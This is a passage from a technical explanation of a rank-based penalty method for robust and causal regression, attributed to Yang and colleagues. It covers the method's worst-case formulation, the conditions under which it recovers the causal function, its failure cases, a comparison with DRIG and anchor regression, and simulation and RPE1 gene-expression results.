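If four patients, sorted by prediction, have squared errors of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the running totals are −0.25, −0.5, −0.25 and 0, and the penalty is about 0.094. If all four squared errors are 2, the penalty is zero. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues replace the hard threshold with a smooth one so that gradients exist.

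The method minimises $\mathbb{E}[(Y-g(X))^2]+\lambda\,\mathcal{T}(g)$, which also has a worst-case form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{T}(g)=\max_h\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q_h}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]-\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{4\lambda}\Big\}.$$

$Q_h$ is the data reweighted by a function $h$ of the prediction's rank, and $\lVert h\rVert$ measures how strongly the weights vary along the ranking. The proof completes a square, as in the one-dimensional identity $\max_h\,(hm-h^2/4\lambda)=\lambda m^2$. A larger λ reduces the penalty on strong reweightings, so it gives protection against stronger shifts, but it doesn't set a hard limit on their size. Like the IRM weight, λ depends on the units of Y. When λ is large, some of the data weights can be negative, and the objective is then an upper bound on the worst case over genuine populations.

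This guarantee covers only changes in the covariates that leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged. It therefore does not cover a change of prescribing policy under hidden confounding, which alters that distribution. DRIG's guarantee does cover such a change.

### When the penalty finds the causal function

As λ grows, the method selects the predictor with the lowest error among those with zero penalty. Yang and colleagues prove that this is the causal function if every predictor $g$ with zero penalty satisfies

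$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,\varepsilon]=0.$$

Under this condition, the error of such a predictor is $\mathbb{E}[(g_0(X)-g(X))^2]+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, which is smallest when $g=g_0$. No test on a single dataset can confirm the condition.

The method fails when X and Y are jointly normal and the least-squares predictor is not the causal one. The least-squares residual is then independent of X, so OLS has zero penalty. OLS also has the lowest error of all predictors, so the method returns it for every λ. The information that separates causes from effects has to come from non-normal noise.

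Hidden confounding of the causes of Y is a separate obstacle. The method assumes that ε, the unexplained part of Y, is independent of $g_0(X)$. This fails in both drug examples, because the dose is part of $g_0(X)$ and is correlated with ε. The method does allow a hidden confounder that affects Y and other covariates, as long as this assumption holds. It suits data in which some covariates are effects of Y better than data in which doctors choose a treatment based on severity that was not recorded.

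Yang and colleagues test the favourable case with one cause of Y, one effect of Y and noise with two peaks. Least squares had a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like the training data, and between 8.9 and 13.9 after three changes to how the effect is generated. With $\lambda=10^6$, the new method had an error of about 4.0 in all four settings, nearly the same as the causal function's error.

A second simulation used a small neural network and 2,000 observations. The fit was closest to the causal function for λ between 100 and 500 and moved away from it at larger λ. In a finite sample, even the causal function has a penalty slightly above zero, and a very large λ favours functions that happen to have a smaller one. The theory suggests that λ should grow like the square root of the sample size, but it does not give the constant. The worst error over the three shifts was lowest at $\lambda=5{,}000$,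 so the values of λ that brought the fit closest to the causal function were not the most robust to these shifts.

### Comparison and combination with DRIG

With several environments, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty within each one and average it across environments. Within each environment, the mean squared error then has to stay constant as the prediction varies, but its level may differ between environments. Adding this average to the DRIG objective gives a combined method. For a linear predictor under DRIG's structural model and $\gamma\ge1$, the combined objective is an upper bound on both DRIG's worst-case risk and the worst-case objective of the synthetic environments. If several predictors have zero penalty in every environment, the combined method with a large λ picks the one with the lowest DRIG objective.

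One simulation adds a weak anchor variable to the example with a cause and an effect. The anchor shifts the effect by −0.3, 0 or 0.3. The worst error over the three test shifts was 13.9 for OLS, 12.7 for DRIG, 6.6 for anchor regression and 4.2 for the new method without the anchor. Using the anchor's values as environments reduced the new method's error to 4.1, and adding DRIG did not reduce it further. DRIG probably did worse than anchor regression because the anchor changes the effect's second moment by only 0.09, less than the sampling error of about 0.2 with roughly 670 observations per anchor value. The anchor shifts the effect's mean by 0.3, which is several times the mean's sampling error.

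In the RPE1 gene data, training environments become more useful as their number grows. Yang and colleagues drew between 0 and 10 of the perturbed training environments at random, added unperturbed cells to bring the total to about 5,000 cells, and tested on the same 50 difficult environments as Shen and colleagues. The table gives the worst mean squared error across those 50 environments, averaged over 20 draws.

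| Perturbed training environments | Pooled OLS | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | not available | same as OLS | 0.74 | same as synthetic |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

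When there are few real environments, nearly all of the gain comes from the synthetic ones, and adding real environments hardly improves the results from using synthetic environments alone. DRIG improves as new perturbations add directions of shift to the training data, and with five or more environments it does better than the synthetic environments alone. The combined method had the lowest error in every row with real environments.

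Each method's error is reported at the setting that worked best on the test data, and a user would not know that setting. Without any real environments, the best λ was at or near the top of the grid in every draw, and there is still no rule for choosing it from the training data. Choosing the 50 hardest test environments again favours methods that move away from OLS. One of the ten training environments perturbs the response gene itself, which the causal theory for several environments does not allow.

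Before fitting, a user can check whether the penalty would change the OLS fit. The user fits OLS on one half of the data, computes the penalty on the other half, multiplies it by the number of observations in that half, and divides by the variance of the squared errors. For the causal function, this statistic exceeds 0.461 only 5% of the time in large samples. A value well above 0.461 means that the OLS error changes with the prediction, so the method will move away from OLS as λ grows. A small value in a large sample means that the method will return nearly the OLS fit at moderate λ. This happens when OLS is already close to the causal function or when the data are close to normal, and the statistic does not distinguish the two cases.
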